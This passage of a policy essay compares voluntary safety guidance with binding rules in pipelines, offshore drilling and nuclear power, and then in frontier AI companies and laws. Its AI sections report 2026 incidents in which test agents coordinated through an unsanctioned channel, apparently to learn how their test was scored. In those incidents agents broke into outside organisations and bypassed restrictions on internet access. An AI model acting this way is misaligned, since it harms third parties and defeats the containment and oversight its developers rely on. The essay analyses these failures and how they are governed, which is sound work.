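A related rule on reporting cyberattacks has taken even longer to become binding. Congress decided in 2022 to replace voluntary reporting with a legal duty, partly because of the Colonial attack. In April 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed a rule that would give companies 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) notes that CISA missed the deadline in the law. CISA then missed its own September target. It sent the final rule for White House review on 1 October 2026, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements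 Closer* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027, more than five years after the attack.

The difference in speed is partly due to the number of organisations covered. TSA's directives apply to a limited group of pipeline operators that it selects, while CISA estimated that its proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors. Public consultation also takes time, but it lets companies point out requirements they cannot meet before a rule takes effect. With TSA's second directive, companies did this only after it was in force.

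### Offshore drilling

The American offshore regulator, then called the Minerals Management Service, began promoting safety management programmes in 1991. Such a programme is a company's system for identifying hazards, controlling changes to equipment and procedures, training workers and learning from accidents. In 1993 the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade body, published a recommended practice on how to set one up. The regulator encouraged companies to adopt it but did not require it. Surveys later in the decade reported wide adoption, especially among the larger producers.

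By 2009 the regulator no longer thought voluntary compliance was enough. It had reviewed several years of accident reports and linked most of the accidents to four parts of the recommended practice, including hazard analysis and the control of changes. In June it proposed making those four parts compulsory. Companies including BP objected, and BP wrote in September that the voluntary programmes had been very successful.

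On 20 April 2010, workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig lost control of a well they were drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. The resulting explosion killed eleven people, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. In October the regulator, by then reorganised and renamed, made the whole recommended practice compulsory. The rule took effect in November and gave companies a year to comply.

BP had a safety management system, under which it should have assessed the risks of late changes to the well's design and procedures. The presidential commission that investigated the blowout found that BP had not assessed those risks properly. The crew also misread a pressure test that should have warned them that oil and gas could enter the well. No regulation or industry standard at the time specified how to carry out or interpret that test, and a rule that required only a management system would not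 have done so either.

The 2010 rule also required regular audits, and a second rule in 2013 gave every worker the authority to stop dangerous work. From 2015 companies had to use accredited outside auditors. A committee of the National Academies had warned in 2012 that checking whether a company's safety system had the required elements would not show whether the system worked. It advised the regulator to combine audits with inspections, safety indicators and confidential reports from workers. The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, argued in 2016 that the rules still relied too much on paperwork. It wanted companies to show that they had reduced major risks, and drilling contractors to share the legal responsibility.

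There is little direct evidence that the audits changed what crews do. Accident rates are a poor guide because the amount of drilling has varied, blowouts on this scale are very rare, and equipment rules and industry practice also changed after 2010. The outside auditors have the same limitation as those in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, since they mainly assess whether a company has a system and follows it.

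### How long the change takes

The table compares both cases with Japan's severe-accident measures and the winter preparation of American power plants.

| Subject | First advice | First binding rule in force | Years between | Triggering event | Time from event to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's accident measures | May 1992 | July 2013 | 21 | Fukushima accident, March 2011 | 28 months |
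| Winter preparation of power plants | August 2011 | April 2023 | 12 | Texas and south-central power cuts, February 2021 | 26 months |
| Pipeline cybersecurity | April 2011 | May 2021 | 10 | Colonial Pipeline attack, May 2021 | 3 weeks |
| Offshore safety management | 1993 | November 2010 | 17 | Deepwater Horizon blowout, April 2010 | 7 months |

The average delay is 15 years, and most of it came before the disaster. The figures depend on which documents are counted. For example, power-plant owners did not have to meet a stated temperature until October 2024, and pipeline companies still have no permanent rule. TSA began reviewing pipeline companies in 2003, eight years before the guidelines.

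The table includes only advice that became law, so it can't show how often advice becomes law. A disaster doesn't always lead to a mandate; the NRC's commissioners kept severe accident guidelines voluntary even after Fukushima. A mandate doesn't always require a disaster in the same industry, either. GAO notes that FERC, the federal energy regulator, approved mandatory cybersecurity standards for the electric grid in 2008, 13 years before TSA imposed any on pipelines. The law firm Morgan Lewis pointed out this difference between the grid and pipelines in its summary of GAO's 2018 findings, more than two years before the Colonial attack.

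If regulators wait for a disaster, firms facing the rarest hazards will rely on voluntary guidance the longest. Suppose an industry has 100 firms, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster in any year. The industry can expect one about every ten years. If each firm's chance is 0.01 per cent, the average wait is a century. The disaster might be much worse in the second case, but regulators would have less reason to act before it happened.

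Reports of high adoption can also prolong the delay before guidance becomes law. Pipeline companies and TSA defended voluntary standards as effective, and BP cited the success of voluntary programmes when it opposed the proposed drilling rule. In both industries, officials knew more about how many firms had adopted the advice than about how well those firms would cope in an emergency.

Voluntary guidance helped regulators write the eventual rules faster, even where it had not made firms ready. TSA's first directive used the guidelines as a checklist, and the drilling rule adopted the industry's recommended practice. But a regulator that copies guidance in a hurry may also leave out what it omitted.

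### The case against binding rules

One objection to binding rules is that they go out of date. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) regulates the physical safety of pipelines, not their security. In April 2026 it issued 40 proposals and final rules at once to amend its regulations and update the industry standards they cite, according to National Law Review's *PHMSA Issues Multiple Rulemakings* (2026). Under its quickest procedure, an updated standard would become binding in January 2027, but a single adverse comment could force PHMSA to start again with a proposal.

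Agencies don't necessarily update voluntary guidance, even though it is easier to change than a rule. TSA took seven years to revise its guidelines. In July 2021 Gordon reported that TSA had not updated its 2010 plan for responding to pipeline attacks, although it had promised to do so periodically. A fixed review date would help keep both guidance and rules current. A rule also stays current longer if it sets the result a company must achieve and lets the company choose the technology.

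The gas and oil pipeline industry made a related argument about flexibility. It said that companies' networks differ and attackers change their methods, so a company required to install a prescribed device may have less money for something more useful. TSA agreed, telling a congressional hearing in 2019 that a voluntary approach coped better with changing threats. JD Supra asks whether this was TSA's considered view or a result of too few staff, since its pipeline branch then had five people, none of them a cybersecurity specialist.

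Parfomak and Jaikaran separate two choices that this argument treats as one. A standard may be voluntary or mandatory, and either kind may prescribe the method or only the result. The industry's case is strongest against mandatory standards that prescribe the method. TSA's 2022 revision addressed much of that case by keeping the legal duty but giving companies more choice about how to comply. Even the more prescriptive 2021 version let companies ask TSA to approve alternatives.

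Critics also fear that firms will do what the rule says and then stop. Suzuki makes this case against Japan's post-Fukushima nuclear rules in *Creating the “shape of this country”*, the conclusion of the country's ten-year inquiry into the accident. He calls them "homework" regulation, a term from Tsuyoshi Shiina, who worked on the earlier parliamentary investigation. The regulator sets the tasks, the company completes them, and both then treat the plant as safe. Power-company executives told the inquiry that the requirements had improved safety to some extent, but that once a company had met a requirement, neither it nor the regulator saw any need to do more.

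Suzuki's most serious concern is that if companies look only for the hazards on the regulator's list, nobody may prepare for a hazard the regulator has overlooked. Officials and the public may also feel safer than they should, which he calls a new "safety myth". He prefers "objective-driven" regulation, in which the regulator sets a goal such as protecting residents in an accident. The company would work out how to achieve it, and the regulator would have to approve the method.

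But Japanese companies did no better on severe accidents when they were free to choose their own measures. No checklist was compulsory, yet they had largely stopped improving those measures by 2002. A broad goal can also let a company postpone the difficult part of meeting it, as TEPCO did with its tsunami height under the 2006 guide. Suzuki's proposal deals with this only if the regulator knows enough to recognize a poor method and is willing to reject it. The proposal also keeps the legal duty, so it supports a different kind of binding rule, not reliance on advice.

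A rule can reduce the danger from overlooked hazards by requiring plants to withstand a specific failure, whatever its cause. Japan's 2013 standards do this for the loss of electrical power. A plant that can cope with a power loss has some protection against a flood, a fire or an event nobody has thought of, provided its emergency equipment survives.

Suzuki adds that Japan's new regulator became isolated in its effort to be independent. George Apostolakis, a former NRC commissioner, told the inquiry that the regulator's requirements were so expensive that they were "killing the industry". Shunichi Tanaka, the regulator's first chairman, defended its policy of meeting companies only in public. He thought private talks would make people suspicious, and that companies could not make strange demands in front of an audience. Suzuki replies that companies can't easily ask in public for a cheaper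 or more sensible rule. Both have a point, given that companies had negotiated the scope of the 1992 programme with officials and helped to narrow it.

Overlapping rules can waste effort too. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), a consultancy's account of a GAO panel, describes how a utility may have to report one cyberattack to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. The people who write these reports may also be the ones trying to contain the attack. CISA's rule would exempt companies from reporting to CISA if they report to another agency that has agreed to share information with it, but the benefit depends on how many agencies sign such agreements.

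Finally, a regulator may not have enough people to enforce a rule. TSA planned to have 34 pipeline security positions by the end of the 2021 financial year, up from five staff in early 2019, but only six were for cybersecurity specialists. Parfomak and Jaikaran doubted that this was enough to write new regulations, verify security plans and enforce them. The inspector general's later findings suggest they were right. But the voluntary programme also needed reviewers, and it nearly stopped when TSA had only one.

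## What AI companies did with voluntary safety commitments

Governments have given frontier AI developers voluntary safety guidance since 2023, and the developers have written much of the detail themselves. Most leading developers have adopted it, at least on paper. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the computers of outside organisations. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser.) Those incidents are the best evidence so far on whether the companies were ready for an emergency partly foreseen in the guidance.

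### Four kinds of voluntary instrument

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. Congress had directed NIST to develop it, and more than 240 organisations contributed, according to the framework. It covers any AI system and almost any harm, so it does not anticipate a particular emergency. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the framework, says a developer should stop work on a system that presents catastrophic risks until it can manage them. But the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so each organisation decides how much risk is too much. NIST also acknowledged that using the framework would not by itself give organisations the right incentives.

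The White House commitments of July 2023 were more specific about the dangers. The Biden administration announced them with seven companies, eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promised "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The tests were to cover biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, a model's use of tools, and its ability to copy itself. Companies also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. The document does not state how much testing is enough or what result should stop a release. The White House called the promises "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

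At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a further set of promises to the British and South Korean governments, and four others joined later. Each company would publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk. If it could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", in the words of the UK government. The frameworks were due before a summit in France in early 2025. Outsiders could check whether a company had met the deadline, but no official could reject a weak threshold, because the companies chose their own, with input from governments "as appropriate".

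Some companies already had such a framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies began publishing them in September 2023. A typical framework names a few dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards the company will add if a model acquires them.

| Instrument | Who wrote it | Emergency it anticipates | Checkable criterion |
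|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management framework, 2023 | NIST, with outside contributors | None in particular | None for acceptable risk |
| White House commitments, 2023 | The White House and the companies | Weapons, cyberattacks, tool use, self-copying | None for how much testing is enough |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Two governments and the companies | "Severe risks", which each company defines | A deadline for publishing a framework |
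| Company frameworks, from 2023 | Each company | Mostly weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research | Varies, and rarely a number |

### Who published a framework

Many companies did not publish a framework, which was the easiest of the Seoul promises to keep. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported in February that most of the original signatories had not fully kept their promise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had still not published a framework by November 2025.

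The number of signatories with a safety framework depends partly on what qualifies as one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with none, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI. It adds that IBM had only summarised its existing practices and that Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to June 2026, reports that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework sixteen months after the French summit.

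About 60 per cent of signatories have a framework, which is the first step towards readiness. Nine in ten generating units had a winter plan before the Texas blackouts, a much higher share. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have frameworks, so the gap matters less than it would if the companies with the most capable models lacked them.

### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of those commitments. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from their wording, and applied them to all 16 companies. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised. The researchers excluded leaks, press reports and anything published after 2024.

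Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague wording. For example, companies had promised to work on "protecting children" without saying what would count as doing so.

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
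| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The average was 52 per cent, according to the abstract on the conference's website. Other versions of the paper give 53 or 54 per cent, but the company scores listed above have an average of about 52.5, so the published figure is the best to use.

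Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. (The body of the paper gives 22.9 per cent, but this does not match its scores for individual companies.) Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and none got full marks. The next lowest average the researchers highlight was 34 per cent, for encouraging outsiders to report faults. The highest average was 92 per cent, for labelling AI-generated sound and images, although half of the companies made no models that generate either.

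Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every danger named in the commitments. They were also the only two to show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave a federal institute access to their models.

These scores measure disclosure, not readiness. A company with excellent security scores zero if it publishes nothing about it, and it may have good reason not to publish, since describing its defences could help a thief. A company can also score well for a measure that does little. An earlier report, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, gives the example of "bug bounties", rewards for people who report faults. Google, Microsoft and Meta had bug bounties that excluded important safety problems, such as tricking a model into helping with misuse. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the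 companies' safety work, told Transformer that even a programme like this arguably complied with the promise.

The scores can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were already closer to what the White House wanted. If so, the scores have the same selection problem as the studies of Responsible Care, which companies also chose whether to join.

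### Newer scores

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve published frameworks, which set out how AI companies plan to handle severe risks, against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

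The researchers also calculated that a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. This comparison relies on what AI companies already do, so it avoids the possible unfairness of holding a new industry to standards that nuclear operators took decades to develop. The largest gap was in governance, where companies could borrow well-understood arrangements such as risk committees and internal audits. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for internal audit.

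Three of the weakest areas matter a good deal for emergencies. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for previously unidentified risks. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. The median score was 6 per cent for measures against loss of control, in which an AI system escapes its developer's direction. Most companies described research they hoped to do on loss of control but did not say what they would do if it happened.

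Companies varied in what they promised to do about incidents. Anthropic scored 50 per cent for promising to develop procedures for pausing training, responding to security incidents and restricting access to a model, while Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft each scored 10 per cent or less. The chipmaker Nvidia promised regular safety drills, the kind of practice that many American reactor owners had let lapse.

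The 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies on the American school scale, where an A is worth 4 points. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The median company, Z.ai, got 0.88. In the area covering plans to control AI systems at least as capable as people, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F.

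These grades are partly a matter of opinion, because the experts weighted the indicators as they liked. Some indicators also have little to do with readiness, such as whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire or endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. But the reviewers also found that companies tested their models mainly in preparation for release and paid much less attention to the dangers of using them internally first, a weakness that soon proved important. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, and it said that some of the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

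Stelling and colleagues scored companies' promises, and the institute relied largely on what companies chose to publish. Neither group ran drills or inspected safeguards, so an NRC inspector who asks a control-room operator to find the accident guidelines learns more about a plant's readiness than either study could show about an AI company's.

### How companies rewrite their own promises

A company that writes its own framework can also weaken it. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two companies' frameworks. In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August it had dropped that commitment and said only that it "may" give such experts fuller versions of its publications. It had also changed a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some cases to "we may notify".

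Google DeepMind removed something close to a design criterion from a threshold for models that speed up AI research. The older version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration, whereas the newer version refers only to "historical rates". The company also began allowing itself to consider how much risk a model would add compared with competitors' models. Neither company clearly justified its changes, so outsiders could not tell whether it had learned something or just wanted more freedom.

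Anthropic made the most widely discussed change. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, the company had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

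Unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic explained its reasons at length. Stelling and colleagues cite the published case for the change, including the argument that rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk. This might happen if failing a test would automatically halt a company's main product, because the staff who interpret the test would be under pressure to find that the model had passed.

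Even Anthropic's earlier policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation.

An invented example shows when this argument holds. Suppose five companies each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of one another, so the chance of at least one disaster is 4.9 per cent. If one company pauses and the others carry on as before, that chance falls to 3.9 per cent. But if the other four take over its customers and hurry, raising each company's chance to 1.25 per cent, the overall chance returns to 4.9 per cent and the pause has not reduced the risk.

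Critics reply that such reasoning excuses every company. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause. If each company's caution depends on its competitors' caution, a lapse by one can lower the standard for all. The critics have the stronger case on preparedness, because no one can prepare for a threshold that moves with the competition. Anthropic's argument works better as a case for regulation that binds every company.

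The competitive argument also does not apply to every kind of harm. One company's pause may only delay the danger when any company's model could supply dangerous knowledge. But if a company's own agents might attack someone during a test, the company can remove that danger by stopping the test, whatever its competitors do.

### The incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data. The agents were being tested on their hacking skills and were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR (2026) reported in its *Brief independent investigation* that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to learn how the test was scored.

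On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that its staff had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests went back as far as April and that harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. The Future of Life Institute mentions an earlier, milder incident in which an Alibaba Cloud agent acted without permission, though the institute's reviewers thought the company had dealt with it properly.

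The voluntary guidance had already covered much of this. The White House commitments, made three years earlier, included testing models for hacking ability and for the effects of letting them use tools. Company frameworks commonly covered cyberattacks, but most of their detail concerned criminals who might misuse a released model and thieves who might steal one. They offered much less against a model that caused harm during its developer's own testing, as the low scores for loss of control suggest. Japan's accident-management programme had a similar gap, since its assessments covered breakdowns inside the plant but not floods.

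| Incident | Detection and disclosure | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. | Paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations, from April | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July. | Halted outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks |
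| OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot during training, 20 September | OpenAI stopped the run and had reported the incident by 25 September. | Paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models |

Both companies did poorly on containment, since their agents reached real systems that should have been out of reach. Detection was also weak. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company did not find until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim had made it public. At Anthropic, at least three months passed between the earliest tests involved and the disclosure. The company may have noticed late, taken a long time to investigate, or both.

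The companies were fairly open once they knew what had happened. On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, and the outside groups METR and Redwood Research published their own. The reports came less than seven weeks after the attack, whereas a pipeline company may never disclose an attack on its computers. Anthropic reported its breaches itself, although they reflected badly on its testing.

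They also paused some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the training that prepares its models for release and a delay to its largest planned run. Anthropic described its own pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). Despite the competitive disadvantage, the companies took these steps within weeks, less time than TEPCO took to decide whether to commission a study.

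But the September incident shows that OpenAI's first round of corrections was not enough. About three weeks after the company resumed its largest run, an agent in training bypassed its restrictions on internet access and reached an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) presents this as the trigger for the wider pause. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. On either account, OpenAI took the stricter measure only after more than one failure. It said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

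The voluntary commitments may have contributed to some of the companies' strengths, which included staff who could investigate, models they could switch off, and outside experts who already knew their systems. There is no way to tell how much worse the incidents would have been without the commitments. By the definition of preparedness used for reactors and power plants, though, the companies were only partly ready. They could respond to the emergency once someone had discovered it, but they had not shown that they could contain it or reliably notice it first.

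### Caution without legal compulsion

The best evidence for voluntary commitments is that companies held back models they could lawfully have released. The Future of Life Institute describes Anthropic's Mythos as one of several systems that their developers judged too dangerous to release without strong restrictions. Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser. In June 2026 Anthropic released a version with more safeguards, called Fable 5. Within days the American government ordered its suspension on national security grounds, evidently because officials thought Anthropic had not been cautious enough.

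In September OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal safety tests. The model had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the same month that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, although he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

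In August, Anthropic paused some training, six months after dropping its general promise to pause. It did more than its written policy required, so the policy was a poor guide to what it would do. That unpredictability is a problem for anyone who relies on voluntary commitments, because the company was equally free to continue training.

The companies were also under pressure. The attack on Hugging Face had publicly embarrassed OpenAI, and a senator opened an inquiry into it in September. In the cost model used earlier, an incident like this raises a firm's estimate of both the chance of an emergency and its share of the loss, so the firm may prepare even without the threat of a penalty. AI developers have an advantage over the owners of coastal reactors because they saw several small failures within a few months, while a reactor owner may wait a lifetime for one large wave. But a company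 learns from small failures only about the dangers they reveal, and there will be no small version of an AI-assisted biological attack to learn from first.

Support for larger pauses has been more hesitant. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. This support depended on other companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None of the three offered to go first or specified what would start a pause, what would end it, and who would decide.

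The most promising new commitment concerns outside scrutiny. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match it. (Later that month, six technology companies also signed a voluntary accord with the White House that covers internal controls and outside auditors.)

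Embedded evaluators could watch a test as it ran, whereas the scoring studies all relied on reading about it afterwards. The nearest precedent is the NRC, which stations inspectors at every American reactor and can close a plant. An evaluator at an AI company would depend on the company for access and perhaps for payment, and the Future of Life Institute found that payments from developers had already compromised the independence of some outside testing. The evaluators' effectiveness will depend largely on whether they may publish their findings without the company's approval, and whether anyone has to stop a test when they object.

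## Which AI safety guidance can be enforced

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit independent evaluators, who would be there at the companies' invitation. Some other AI safety guidance is backed by law. By December 2026, the European Union and California had binding rules for frontier AI developers, and New York and Illinois had similar laws due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The American laws mostly require companies to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. The European law also requires them to reduce severe risks, but doesn't set the level that those risks must be reduced to.

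### The European Union's law and its voluntary code

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the main ones. Every supplier must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Suppliers of the most advanced models must also address the risk of large-scale harm, including from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

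The details are in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. Meta has the same legal duties but must show the Commission by other means that it meets them. Signing therefore saves a company the work of designing and defending its own method. The Act also lets the Commission consider a company's commitments under the code when setting a fine. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, now assumes that suppliers have either signed the code or prepared an alternative, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the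 AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents AI suppliers in Europe.

The code is therefore compliance guidance, like the NRC's regulatory guides for reactors. But it leaves the central judgement to each signatory company, which defines the level of severe risk it considers acceptable. A lax definition will remain in place unless officials know enough to challenge it.

The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrections and restrict a model's sale in the EU. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The 3 per cent limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

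So far the Commission has mainly requested information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had published no summary of their training material and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

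In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, disclosed that the EU AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents attacked other organisations. The office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had fined either company or evaluated their models.

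The Act is the strictest AI law in force, but it may not cover these incidents, which were the worst AI failures of 2026. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it applies to models that escape from a test, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute its scope. This is probably because the Act regulates models that companies put on the European market, and OpenAI had not released one of the two models behind the July attack.

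### State laws in the United States

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI safety, so the binding rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and its requirements are strictest for those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

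These large developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that every frontier developer, large or not, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident threatens someone's life, the deadline is 24 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

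SB 53 enforces the framework a company writes for itself. A large developer breaks the law if it publishes no framework, fails to follow the one it published, or makes materially false statements about its compliance, but it can legally choose a weak threshold. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports Anthropic's view that the law applies a principle of "trust but verify" through disclosure rather than technical requirements.

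However, SB 53 does little to verify compliance and does not require outside audits. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, had included them in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Wiener said audits might return under the next governor.

Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes California's SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026 and which requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots. These audits would not show whether a developer can contain its agents during a test.

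SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident also fits the 2026 attacks poorly. According to National Law Review's summary, a loss of control counts if it results in death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported injuries from the attack on Hugging Face. An incident can also count if a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, which may have happened. But a company whose agents broke into another firm's computers could argue that it had nothing to report.

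New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties apply when a large developer fails to file a required report or makes a false statement, according to the governor's announcement in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. A developer would therefore probably not be penalized for having a weak plan if it described the plan honestly.

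The main difference from California is that New York has set up an office to oversee the developers. It can make rules, and large developers must register with it and help fund it. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help it review their frameworks. The office is still small. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported in September that it had just made its first full-time hire, although experienced staff from the state's financial regulator were already helping and more recruits were due. New York's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

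Illinois's SB 315 has requirements similar to those in California's law and adds independent compliance audits. The audits fill the most obvious gap in California's law, but outside certification had no clear effect in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

All the state laws also face some political risk. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order discouraging states from regulating AI, and Congress could pass a federal law that overrides theirs.

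### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

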